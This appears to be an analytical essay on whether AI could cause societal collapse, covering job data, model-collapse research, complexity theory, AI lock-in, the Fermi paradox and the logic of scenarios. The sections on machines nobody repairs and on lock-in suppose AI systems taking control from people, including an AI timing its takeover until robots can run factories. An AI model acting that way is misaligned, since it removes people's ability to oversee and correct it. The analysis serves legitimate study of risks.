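There is little sign that AI is bringing down the American economy as a whole. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, and the Los Angeles Times puts unemployment at about 4.1 per cent. Layoffs in October were the lowest in more than two years. But particular jobs can change without affecting total employment, and high interest rates and tariffs also affected hiring in this period, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of AI.

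Some groups may already be losing work. In the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, the layoff rate rose to 2.7 per cent in October, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a working paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, for early signs that AI is affecting entry-level workers most. If companies are hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff, layoff figures will miss much of the effect. Employers hired 5.37 million people in October, fewer than in September, even though they advertised more jobs. The totals do not show whether companies wanted fewer workers or could not find suitable ones.

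Company announcements are weaker evidence. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that companies gave AI as a main reason in over half the cases. But a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Even if every such claim were true, AI would account for somewhat more than 50,000 layoffs in a year, while American employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month.

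The loop could still start later than it does in the memo. The early signs would be falling pay and employment among experienced office workers, followed by lower spending in high-income households. Defaults on loans to software companies would rise next, and then borrowers with excellent credit in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle would miss mortgage payments. In the memo, the United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter. A delay would matter to the argument because the crisis CitriniResearch describes depends on AI moving faster than governments can respond.

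## Could AI systems, or a society run by them, break down from within?

The economic arguments assume that AI keeps improving. Other writers expect AI models to get worse as they learn from one another's output, or expect a society run by AI to break down from within. Researchers have produced this kind of decline in AI models in small experiments, and developers can probably avoid its severe forms. Nobody can experiment on an AI-run society, so claims about its future rest on theories about human societies and guesses about who would hold power.

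### When AI models learn from AI models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and earlier models now write a growing share of that text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the resulting danger, model collapse, to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation described something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

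Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases, or tails, in its data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is sampling. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease, a sample of 5,000 sentences will more often than not leave it out, and the next model, trained on that sample, cannot learn about it. Limits on what a model can represent and on how well training works may add errors.

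The measured decline was not catastrophic. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in a 2023 version of the experiment the models' error rose, fell back and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random tenth of the original data into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

### The simplest case

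The effect of sampling is easiest to see in a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult heights. Suppose heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A model estimates their average and variance (the square of the standard deviation) from 100 real heights, then generates 100 artificial ones. The next model learns only from those artificial heights, and the process repeats.

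The standard method of estimation, maximum likelihood, chooses the average and variance that make the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. With *n* samples, it finds on average (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, a factor that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give for the first generation. With 100 samples, each generation therefore keeps 99 per cent on average. After 100 generations, this much is left:

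0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, or about 37 per cent.

The standard deviation has then shrunk from 10 centimetres to about 6. Even if the average had not moved, about one person in 2,100 in the model would be more than 20 centimetres taller than average, compared with one in 44 in reality.

Single runs vary widely around that 37 per cent. About half would keep less than 13 per cent of the variance, while a minority would keep much more, which raises the average. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the underestimate, and the average over many runs then stays at 100 per cent. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run still eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 samples, about half of the corrected runs would have lost more than 60 per cent of their variance after 100 generations.

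More data greatly slows the decline. With a million samples, 100 generations of maximum likelihood would keep 99.99 per cent of the variance on average. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) find that the number of generations before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. They also find that, in a simple model of text, a word that occurs 10 times in the original has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, while one that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive. Real language models are far more complicated, but they also learn from trillions of words.

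### Keeping the original data

These calculations assume that each generation's data replace all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding new data to the old. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

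They also explained the difference mathematically for linear regression, a method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. Suppose the first model has an error of *E*, measured as an average squared error. If the data are replaced each time, every generation adds another *E*, so the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*. If the data accumulate, the output of generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the dataset, and because the error is squared, its contribution shrinks to 1/*i*². The total is then:

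*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64 *E*.

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its starting size if new data replace the old, and about 1.6 times if new data are added to the old.

Models can still lose quality when the error is limited. Models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse even when the data accumulated, and they seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. The language experiment was also unusual because OpenAI's models had written the original stories, so even its "real" data were artificial.

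### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. One counts any rise in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and two research teams disagreed about whether the model had collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all existing data after each training run, but they expect models to lose some rare data. Two of them also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their conclusion is not an independent check on that study.

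Turgeman and Tirer examine a more realistic case, in which every new batch of data mixes human and artificial material and nobody can tell them apart. They prove that, for a normal distribution, the estimates still approach the truth if a fixed share of each batch, however small, is human. But progress slows once more than half of each batch is artificial, and it becomes extremely slow as the artificial share approaches 100 per cent. A developer who can identify and remove artificial data could therefore make the estimates much more accurate.

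Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic. They write that even a small proportion of artificial data can cause collapse and that a collapsed model can hardly recover. The first claim may partly reflect a stricter definition of collapse. The second is less alarming because a developer who has kept the earlier model and its data can go back to them. Xie and Hu also list several remedies, including watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI output that would let developers filter it out.

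The evidence so far favours the optimists. Turgeman and Tirer observe that AI models have continued to improve dramatically while developers still train them on unfiltered data. Models could still lose rare knowledge. A medical model, for example, could do well on common illnesses while getting worse at unusual ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes the fear that relying on such models will also narrow people's ideas, and treats variety among models as a protection. The decline could bring down a society only if it went unnoticed until people had lost the skills to manage without AI and developers could no longer reverse it.

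### Does AI make complexity cheaper?

A society could also fail while each of its AI systems worked as designed. Tainter, whose definition of collapse is the usual starting point, attributes collapse to the energy and labour that societies use to solve problems. A society tends to respond to a problem by adding something, such as an office, a law, a new kind of specialist or a longer supply line, and each addition uses energy and labour for as long as it exists. Societies start with the solutions that bring the most benefit for the resources they use, so later ones tend to bring less. Eventually the society uses so much to maintain itself that it has little left to deal with a bad harvest or an invasion, and some of its members may prefer to do without the society.

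Rome is Tainter's best-known example. Conquest brought in grain, metals and slaves, but the empire then had to pay for garrisons, roads and officials across a larger territory. These costs remained when there were no more rich neighbours to conquer. He notes that many people in the western provinces welcomed the invaders, which makes sense if they were paying for an empire they no longer gained much from.

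Tainter's theory is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure the total benefit of a society's complexity. In a 1989 review, the historian E. L. Jones called Tainter's account of modern production costs "unconvincingly dire". Tainter accepts that a new technology or source of energy can raise the returns on complexity again, at least for a time.

AI might be such a technology. An AI system that checks a tax return in seconds makes a complicated tax code cheaper to run. It also makes it easier for officials to write a longer code, and for companies to find loopholes that the officials then have to close. A simple calculation shows how both effects can occur together. Let *C* be the amount of complexity in a society, and suppose that each unit costs 2 and that the total benefit grows more and more slowly:

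net benefit = 20√*C* − 2*C*.

The best amount is 25 units, which gives a net benefit of 50. Suppose AI halves the cost of each unit. The best amount rises to 100 units, and the net benefit doubles to 100. But the society's total spending on complexity also doubles, from 50 to 100. If the AI then fails and the old cost returns, the society spends 200 for benefits worth 200, so its net benefit falls to zero. It could go back to 25 units and live as well as it did before AI, if it knew which offices to close and people could still run the rest.

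Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) argue in *A World of Views* that intelligent agents build models of their surroundings and use them to change those surroundings, which then become harder to model. They think change already outpaces understanding, for example in financial markets and the world economy. More capable AI might help understanding catch up by improving the models, or leave it further behind by speeding up the changes. A government could look for early signs of either effect by comparing the staff time and computing needed to settle a typical case before and after its offices adopt AI.

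### Competition that destroys its own basis

In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), Ted Kaczynski argued that competition alone would destroy a technological society. Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and published the book from prison. This section considers only the argument in its second chapter, which resembles older arguments about overfishing and arms races.

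He begins with "self-propagating systems", his term for things that tend to maintain and spread themselves, such as animals, companies and states. When they compete, those that take every short-term advantage defeat those that hold back for the sake of the future. His example is a forest that several kingdoms share. A kingdom that clears its trees can grow more food and support a larger army, so it conquers a neighbour that keeps its trees. Reckless kingdoms come to control the whole region, and then the loss of the forest ruins them all.

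In the past, slow transport limited such a disaster to one region. Modern transport and communication let a few competitors operate across the world, so Kaczynski expected worldwide damage that would eventually kill all complex life. He thought the same selection would continue if machines replaced people.

The timing of the damage deserves more weight than it gets in this argument. Suppose a reckless company grows 5 per cent a year faster than a careful rival that starts at the same size, but its recklessness will eventually ruin it. If the ruin takes thirty years, the reckless company will by then be more than four times as large as its rival and may have bought it. If it takes two years, it will be only 10 per cent larger, and the careful company will probably survive to replace it. Short-sighted competition is therefore most dangerous when the harm is slow and falls on everyone.

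Competitors can also agree to restrain one another. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries stopped making most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each could have saved money by continuing. Efforts to limit greenhouse gases have been much less successful, so such agreements are not reliable. AI might help competitors check whether others are keeping an agreement, or let them act too quickly for anyone to check.

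The argument is also harder to apply to an AI-run society because machines don't need forests, fish or clean air, so they could ruin the living world without ruining themselves. That would be a catastrophe for people, but the machines' own society would collapse only if competition among them destroyed something they needed, such as their power supply or the factories that make their parts.

### Machines that nobody repairs

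Informal stories often end with that kind of shortage. In Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "There Will Come Soft Rains", an automated house goes on cooking breakfast and cleaning the floors after a nuclear war has killed the family. A fire breaks out, the house runs out of water to fight it, and the machinery burns. In a larger version, AI systems would take control from people, run the world for some years and then fail because they could not replace their own parts.

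An AI civilisation could break down physically if it could not replace its processors. If 15 per cent of them failed each year and it could make no new ones, it would have about a fifth left after ten years and less than a twentieth after twenty. Making advanced processors takes very pure materials, extremely precise machines and thousands of specialised suppliers, and people currently do much of this work.

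But a capable AI would presumably know this. It could keep people working, or wait to take control until robots could run the mines and factories. The scenario therefore requires a reason for the AI to take control too early. It might misjudge its own abilities, have no long-term plan, or gain control by accident in a war that also destroys the factories.

*Dateline* (2024), a story by the futurist David Wood dated 1 January 2036, applies the last of these situations to a single surviving AI instead of a civilisation. Governments have ignored a series of warnings, including an engineered virus that killed nearly a billion people in 2028. The climate then tips into a new state, and attempts to use AI to repair it help some regions and harm others. The harmed regions release another virus, their enemies respond with malicious software, and nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI systems launch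 unexpectedly. The narrator is an AI that survived because it was disconnected from the rest of the world's electronics, and its power is running out.

In Wood's story, human conflicts destroy both people and machines. The narrator's failing power supply illustrates that an AI needs energy, but it is little evidence of whether a working AI society could maintain itself. The narrator admits it has too little data about the final events, so the most important part of the chain of events is a guess even within the story. Wood calls the scenario "self-unfulfilling" because he hopes readers will prevent it, and he ends with a list of ways to do so.

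### Why an AI-run society might last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, would make lock-in possible. Lock-in is a state in which a society's institutions or values stay stable for a very long time. They think an institution built on AGI could pursue the same aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

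According to one argument, an AI-run institution could avoid the usual causes of change in human institutions, where leaders die, successors have other ideas, officials disobey and foreign armies invade. AI does not age, and an institution could store a complete AI that understands its aims and consult it whenever a question arose. Loyal AI officials and soldiers would not rebel. If the world's main powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, no outsider could easily overthrow it.

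Copying protects the aims from accidental change. Suppose that an institution keeps three copies of a record, that each has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and that it always trusts the version on which two copies agree. Two or more copies would have to fail in the same year to defeat this method. The probability is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400.

With five copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same year falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the institution can repair any damaged copy before the next year. Exact copying avoids the loss of information that can occur when a model learns from another model's output, so model collapse doesn't prove that AI must decay.

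But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. More copies don't protect against an error they all share, such as a mistake in the original record or a design flaw in all the loyal AI soldiers. Finnveden and his colleagues' argument therefore depends on the institution's designers getting the AI's aims and loyalty right in the first place, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

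A society also has to learn, because it will meet problems that its founders did not foresee. An AI that never changes may respond badly to them, but if it learns, its aims might drift. The institution could let working copies learn while an unchanged original reviews their decisions, but the original might not understand decisions that depend on centuries of new knowledge.

### Competition or control?

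Kaczynski and Finnveden's group could both be right, because they describe different situations. Kaczynski's argument requires several powerful rivals whom nobody can restrain, while lock-in requires one dominant institution or an agreement its members can enforce. An institution without rivals would not have to destroy its surroundings to stay ahead, though it could still do so by mistake. The period before anyone gained that much control might be the most dangerous, since rivals could do enormous damage while competing for it.

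Tainter's theory raises a different difficulty for lock-in. An institution might preserve its aims perfectly and still use more and more resources on each new problem, until it could no longer maintain its power stations. To answer this, defenders of lock-in have to assume that AI keeps finding enough energy to meet its growing needs, or solutions that require few enough resources. Because of the repair problem, they must also assume that machines can replace every part they depend on. A very advanced AI might conceivably meet both assumptions, but present-day AI has met neither.

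Lasting aims can also be terrible ones. A dictatorship that no one could ever remove would be a disaster, though not a societal collapse.

### Does a silent sky point to AI?

If AI regularly destroyed the societies that built it, that could explain why nobody has detected an alien civilisation. The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed this in 2024, suggesting that AI could be a "great filter", a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past. He argued that AI advances faster than the ability to settle other planets, so a civilisation has no refuge when its AI causes a disaster. He estimated that technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

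Suppose a civilisation capable of sending radio signals appears somewhere in our galaxy every 50 years. If each lasts a million years, about 20,000 exist at any time. If each lasts 200 years, only about four do, and they would be very hard to find among more than 100 billion stars. Short lifetimes could therefore explain why we have detected no signals, but the 200-year figure is an assumption about AI, not a measurement of any civilisation.

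Many other things could explain the silence equally well. Life may rarely begin, or rarely become intelligent. Civilisations may destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or diseases, or survive for ages without sending signals we would recognise. Astronomers have also searched only a small part of the sky, at a limited range of frequencies.

Suppose that, before looking, someone gives a 10 per cent probability to AI destroying nearly all civilisations, 60 per cent to the other explanations for silence, and 30 per cent to a galaxy full of civilisations that are easy to detect. Silence would be 90 per cent likely if AI were the cause, practically certain under the other explanations, and 10 per cent likely in the crowded galaxy. After finding silence, the person should give AI:

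(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent.

AI is now slightly more likely to be the cause of the silence, but only because a crowded galaxy is less likely. The combined probability of the other explanations has also risen, to about 83 per cent. The silence is not evidence for AI over explanations that predict it just as strongly.

Garrett's proposal also has to explain why no one has detected the AI itself. An AI that destroyed its makers and then lasted for millions of years, which is possible according to the lock-in argument, might spread to other stars or build things that telescopes could detect. For telescopes to find nothing, the AI would have to fail soon after its makers or remain hard to see. Supporting Garrett's explanation would require evidence that rival explanations do not predict, such as the remains of many civilisations that invented computers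 and disappeared soon afterwards.

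## What can a what-if scenario prove?

Most collapse arguments conclude that something could happen. "Could" may mean that an outcome is conceivable, that it is consistent with what we know, that it is plausible, or that it has a particular probability. Writers often give evidence for one of these claims and then rely on a stronger one.

Suppose twelve countries let the same AI model control their electricity grids. A fault in the model shuts down all twelve grids on the same day, and none of them works again for a year.

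### From conceivable to probable

An outcome is conceivable if someone can describe it without contradiction. The grid scenario passes this test, but so do many things that cannot happen. Before chemists knew what water is made of, anyone could have imagined water without hydrogen, which is impossible. *The Possibility Bias Is Not Justified* criticises philosophers for asserting possibilities with little or no argument while demanding a great deal of it for claims of necessity. The claim that the grids could fail for a year is a claim about the world, so it needs support just as much as the claim that they could not.

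Gregor Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, counts a development as possible only if it is consistent with current knowledge. Checking this for the grids would require finding out how engineers restart a dead network, whether they can disconnect the model, and how long their fuel would last. It isn't enough that a year-long blackout breaks no law of physics. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, distinguishes physical possibility, where no law of nature rules something out, from technical possibility, where people can build it.

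To call the scenario plausible, we need positive reasons to expect its steps, such as evidence that many grid operators were buying the same model or that their staff could no longer work without it. The outages of 2024 and 2025 make a simultaneous failure plausible, but they count against a year-long failure because engineers restored most services within hours or days. Plausibility has no agreed scale, so two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the scenario is plausible.

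A probability needs support, such as a record of similar events, a model that has passed tests, or forecasters who have done well on similar questions. Betz describes two ways people produce probabilities without it. One is to count scenarios. A review of 162 energy scenarios concluded that some renewable sources were more likely than others to become important, but the count depends on which scenarios researchers chose to write. Similarly, if eight out of ten published stories about AI end badly, it does not follow that the chance of a bad ending is 80 per cent. The other way is to ask experts without checking that they have any skill at the question. In one climate study that Betz cites, the experts' probabilities were inconsistent with one another. Critch's 50 per cent estimate for a gradual handover to AI and extinction is open to the same objection.

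Even a good model may not justify a probability. Joel Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* gives the example of a system of Atlantic currents that might collapse this century. Climate models from about 2010 could simulate the collapse only if modellers added roughly ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of how much had caused it in the past. Nobody could work out how this weakness affected the models' predictions, so any probability based on them was unreliable by an unknown amount. The philosopher Corey Dethier objects that a simplified model can still be reliable. Katzav replies that his complaint is that scientists usually cannot tell what a model's past successes and failures imply about its new predictions, not that models are simplified. Climate scientists can at least compare their models with more than a century of measurements,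 while nobody has any measurements of a society run by AI.

### Do thought experiments produce new knowledge?

A scenario contains no new observations, so it is not obvious how anyone could learn from it. Philosophers have debated the same question about thought experiments in physics, and their favourite example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, as Aristotle's followers believed, then a light ball tied to a heavy one should hold it back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should fall faster. From this contradiction, without doing an experiment, Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed.

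The philosopher James Robert Brown thinks a few thought experiments like this one give us knowledge of nature that comes neither from observation nor from logic alone. In his view, laws of nature are abstract things that the mind can sometimes grasp directly, much as he believes mathematicians grasp facts about numbers.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that thought experiments are arguments in disguise. Their premises come from experience, the conclusion follows by ordinary reasoning, and the colourful details are unnecessary. He points out that Galileo's argument relies on the unstated premise that speed of fall depends only on weight. Without it, the contradiction shows only that something besides weight matters. In air, a crumpled sheet of paper falls faster than a flat one of the same weight. Norton adds that people have invented thought experiments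 with opposite conclusions. He can settle such a conflict by checking the premises, while Brown has to explain how we know which of two insights is genuine.

Norton's view is the more useful one for collapse scenarios. Brown's would not help their authors much even if it were right, because he applies it to a few cases about laws of nature, and no law of nature determines whether a hospital keeps paper forms. Following Norton, we can rewrite the grid story as an argument:

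1. Twelve countries run their grids with one AI model.
2. A fault in the model stops every copy at once.
3. Nobody can run the grids without the model.
4. Nobody can repair or replace the model within a year.
5. Therefore the twelve countries have no grid electricity for a year.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The story gives no evidence for the premises, but it shows which ones the author needs. A reader may also learn from the details. She may know that petrol pumps need electricity but never have realised that repair crews would run out of fuel without it. Norton can accept this, because arguments often reveal consequences of what we already know.

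### Explaining how something is possible

Some explanations only remove a reason to think that something could not happen. In 1957 the philosopher William Dray gave the example of a radio listener who hears that a baseball player has caught a ball high up against a twenty-foot fence. The listener doesn't understand how anyone could reach that high until he learns that the player had climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation. They now also use the term for accounts of how something could happen, whether or not it ever did, as opposed to accounts of how it actually happened.

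The economist Thomas Schelling produced a famous what-if scenario around 1970. He placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The board separated into large blocks even when he required only about a third of a coin's neighbours to match it. Schelling had shown that a city can become sharply divided even if its residents have only mild preferences, but not why any real city was divided. In many American cities, lenders and property rules had kept black families out of white districts.

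Some collapse arguments similarly show how an outcome could happen. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs explains how companies could harm themselves by automating, even if their directors saw the harm coming. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose control of their society without any hostile AI. The layoff model is a good answer to a minister who says that ruinous automation cannot happen because directors would foresee it, but it hardly affects her claim if she says only that such automation is unlikely.

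Such an explanation is only as good as its assumptions. Betz warns that a computer model containing assumptions we know to be false does not establish that its result is possible. For example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model assumes that wages never change, so it matters that they also found too much automation in versions without that assumption.

### Shown possible, refuted or undecided

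Betz proposes sorting imagined futures into those shown to be possible, those refuted, and those still undecided. He calls the first group "verified", but he explains in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, also from 2016, that this means only that the future is consistent with what we know. It may never happen. *What's the worst case?* (2019) traces the scheme to his 2010 paper on climate predictions.

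The claims in earlier sections fall into all three groups. We know that a single faulty update can disrupt hospitals and airlines around the world for days, because one did in 2024. CitriniResearch's scenario had American job openings falling below 5.5 million by October 2026. They did not, which refutes the scenario with its original dates but not a version that starts later. Whether an AI failure could leave a country without a government or trade for decades is undecided, as are most scenarios that end in societal collapse.

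People often treat undecided futures as if someone had refuted them. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published a range for future sea level rise based entirely on climate models. Those models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, an important process. A rise above the range was therefore undecided, but the report did not mention that possibility. The IPCC later added upper limits that did not depend on the models alone.

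Refuting every published scenario in which AI causes societal collapse would not prove that AI is safe either, because there might be others that nobody has thought of. The same problem arose with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Before it began work, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that no consistent theory allowed such black holes to be stable and to absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that a theory nobody had thought of might allow them.

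It is also harder to show that a whole scenario is possible than to show that each step is. Suppose AI replaces nearly all of a country's tax clerks, and later a strike by tax clerks bankrupts the government. Either could happen in some country, but after the first, too few clerks would remain for a strike to bankrupt the government. Hopeful scenarios have a further problem, because an outcome can be possible even if no one can bring it about. Betz's example is that the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, which no one can arrange. Similarly, a story in which governments restrain AI just in time may describe a possible future that they have no way to reach.

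Katzav objects to the usual definition, by which a future is possible unless we recognise that our knowledge rules it out. He wants possible futures to be consistent with our knowledge of how the climate basically works, and to overlap with what the climate really has the potential to do. His criticism applies more strongly to AI. We know so little about how an AI-run government would behave that almost any story about one is possible by the usual definition.

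### Hansson's test of the opposite effect

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, examines mere possibility arguments in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of molecules. A mere possibility argument draws a practical conclusion solely from the fact that an action can lead to some outcome. In the negative form, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so we should not do A. In the positive form, A can lead to B and B is good, so we should do A.

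Hansson accepts some arguments of this kind. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. He should listen, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, because he loses nothing by putting it down. But suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body, because the devices might be poisonous after years of use. They might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so people could also die if the research stops.

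Anyone can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, since almost any action might start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The first is whether there is an opposite effect at least as plausible and important as the original one. The second is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action. For example, critics of nanotechnology warned of a growing gap between those who had it and those who did not, but Hansson points out that almost any useful new technology could create such a gap.

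Reduced to a mere possibility argument, the dependence argument is that countries should not let AI control electricity grids because this can cause a society to collapse. But AI control might also prevent a collapse, by detecting a failing part or a cyberattack that human operators would have missed. If we know only that both effects are possible, the argument fails, because we cannot say that the first is more plausible, and preventing a collapse is as important as not causing one. This doesn't mean that countries should adopt AI control, since the arguments for and against it are equally good and cancel each other out.

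A defender could reply that the danger comes from many grids sharing one model and from operators losing their skills, and that AI could detect faults just as well if countries used different models and their operators kept practising. This version passes the test, but it supports the narrower conclusion that countries should keep a variety of models and regular manual practice. Hansson's second test narrows it further, because a solar storm could also bring down a grid, and the 2024 failure came from ordinary software. AI may be different in that the grid, the waterworks and the repair crews could all come to depend on the same model, so the defender most needs to support that claim.

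Betz calls arguments from opposite effects weak and preliminary, because a fuller comparison of the options would replace them. Hansson describes the tests as a beginning. For arguments that survive the tests, he refers to signs of a serious case from his earlier work: the danger is new, has no limits in space or time, and disturbs a complex system that is in balance. A worldwide failure of AI would show all of these signs, which is a reason to investigate it before other remote possibilities but does not make it more likely. How to act when nobody knows the probability is a separate problem.

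### When "if" turns into "then"

Nordmann, a German philosopher of science, complained that writers on the ethics of new technology start a sentence with an "if" about what might become possible and end it with a consequence that demands attention now. His example is research on extending life. We can reasonably say that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Dropping the "if" turns this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

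Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues at its present rate. That warning led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it. He thinks speculative ethics skips such questions about the present. He also argues that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, and that worrying about imaginary futures leaves less of it for existing technologies that need it.

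The British philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and would rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, whether or not it concerned the present. If an outcome would be bad enough, it may be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* also argues, drawing partly on the history of environmental ethics, that speculation can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

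Roache is right that a subject can deserve attention before it becomes real. One of Nordmann's examples was the proposal that criminal law should hold machines responsible if they came to act more independently. Today's AI agents partly meet that condition, but it still doesn't follow that criminal law should change, which supports Nordmann's complaint about the form of the argument. Roache's point about very bad outcomes also needs a limit because, as Hansson showed, people can invent a terrible outcome for almost any action.

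Someone who worries about dependence on AI can answer Nordmann's complaint by asking the questions he says others skip. Researchers can find out today how many hospitals use the same model and whether their staff could work without it. Writers can explain why they are imagining a technology. The Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* discusses the "God Machine", an imaginary device that stops people from forming seriously immoral intentions. Philosophers use it to analyse freedom, and nobody expects to build one. In some debates about drugs that improve thinking, it is less clear whether the author is analysing an idea or advising schools.

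### Fiction as evidence

Novels and films raise a similar problem. The 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how people respond when he asks them to suppose that someone builds a very intelligent AI. They reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They treat the film as a case from history, as if the war had happened somewhere else, though they don't believe it is a prophecy.

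Yudkowsky argues that even a careful novelist is not making a forecast, because a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give probabilities for several outcomes or admit that she doesn't know. Commercial pressures also shape fiction. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that films never show humanity suddenly dying out with no warning and no successor, because nobody would enjoy watching it.

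He also warns against starting a discussion by asking whether a particular film will come true. Yudkowsky imagines that the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, would need 100 bits of evidence just to reach even odds, where each bit doubles the odds in its favour. On that assumption, 98 bits would make it about 20 per cent likely, and 105 would make it about 97 per cent likely. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the plot worth considering, and someone who takes it from a film hasn't gathered that evidence.

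Forster's "The Machine Stops" can still be useful because it describes a repair system that depends on the machine it repairs, and engineers can look for the same arrangement in a real data centre. If they find it, the evidence comes from the data centre. The deaths in Forster's story are not evidence, because he invented them.

### How much should a story change our minds?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can express this as a number. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a societal collapse this century, and then you read a coherent story about how it would happen. What matters is how much more likely the story was to exist if the collapse is coming than if it is not. Collapse stories are popular and fairly easy to write. Say that someone would have written this one with a probability of 95 per cent if the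 collapse is coming, and 90 per cent if it is not. Your new probability should be:

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.053, or about 5.3 per cent.

The story has barely changed the probability, although for psychological reasons it may feel much more convincing. The 5 per cent is invented, but the result does not depend on it. Someone who began at 20 per cent would move to about 21. Ten such stories would raise 5 per cent to about 8 if they were written independently, but writers on AI read one another's work, so the real effect would be smaller.

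With the same figures, a failed attempt to write a coherent story would be stronger evidence than a success. Failure is 5 per cent likely if the collapse is coming and 10 per cent likely if it is not, so it would reduce your estimate of the chance of collapse from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. But the attempt would have to be serious, because an author who gave up after an afternoon might have failed only for lack of effort.

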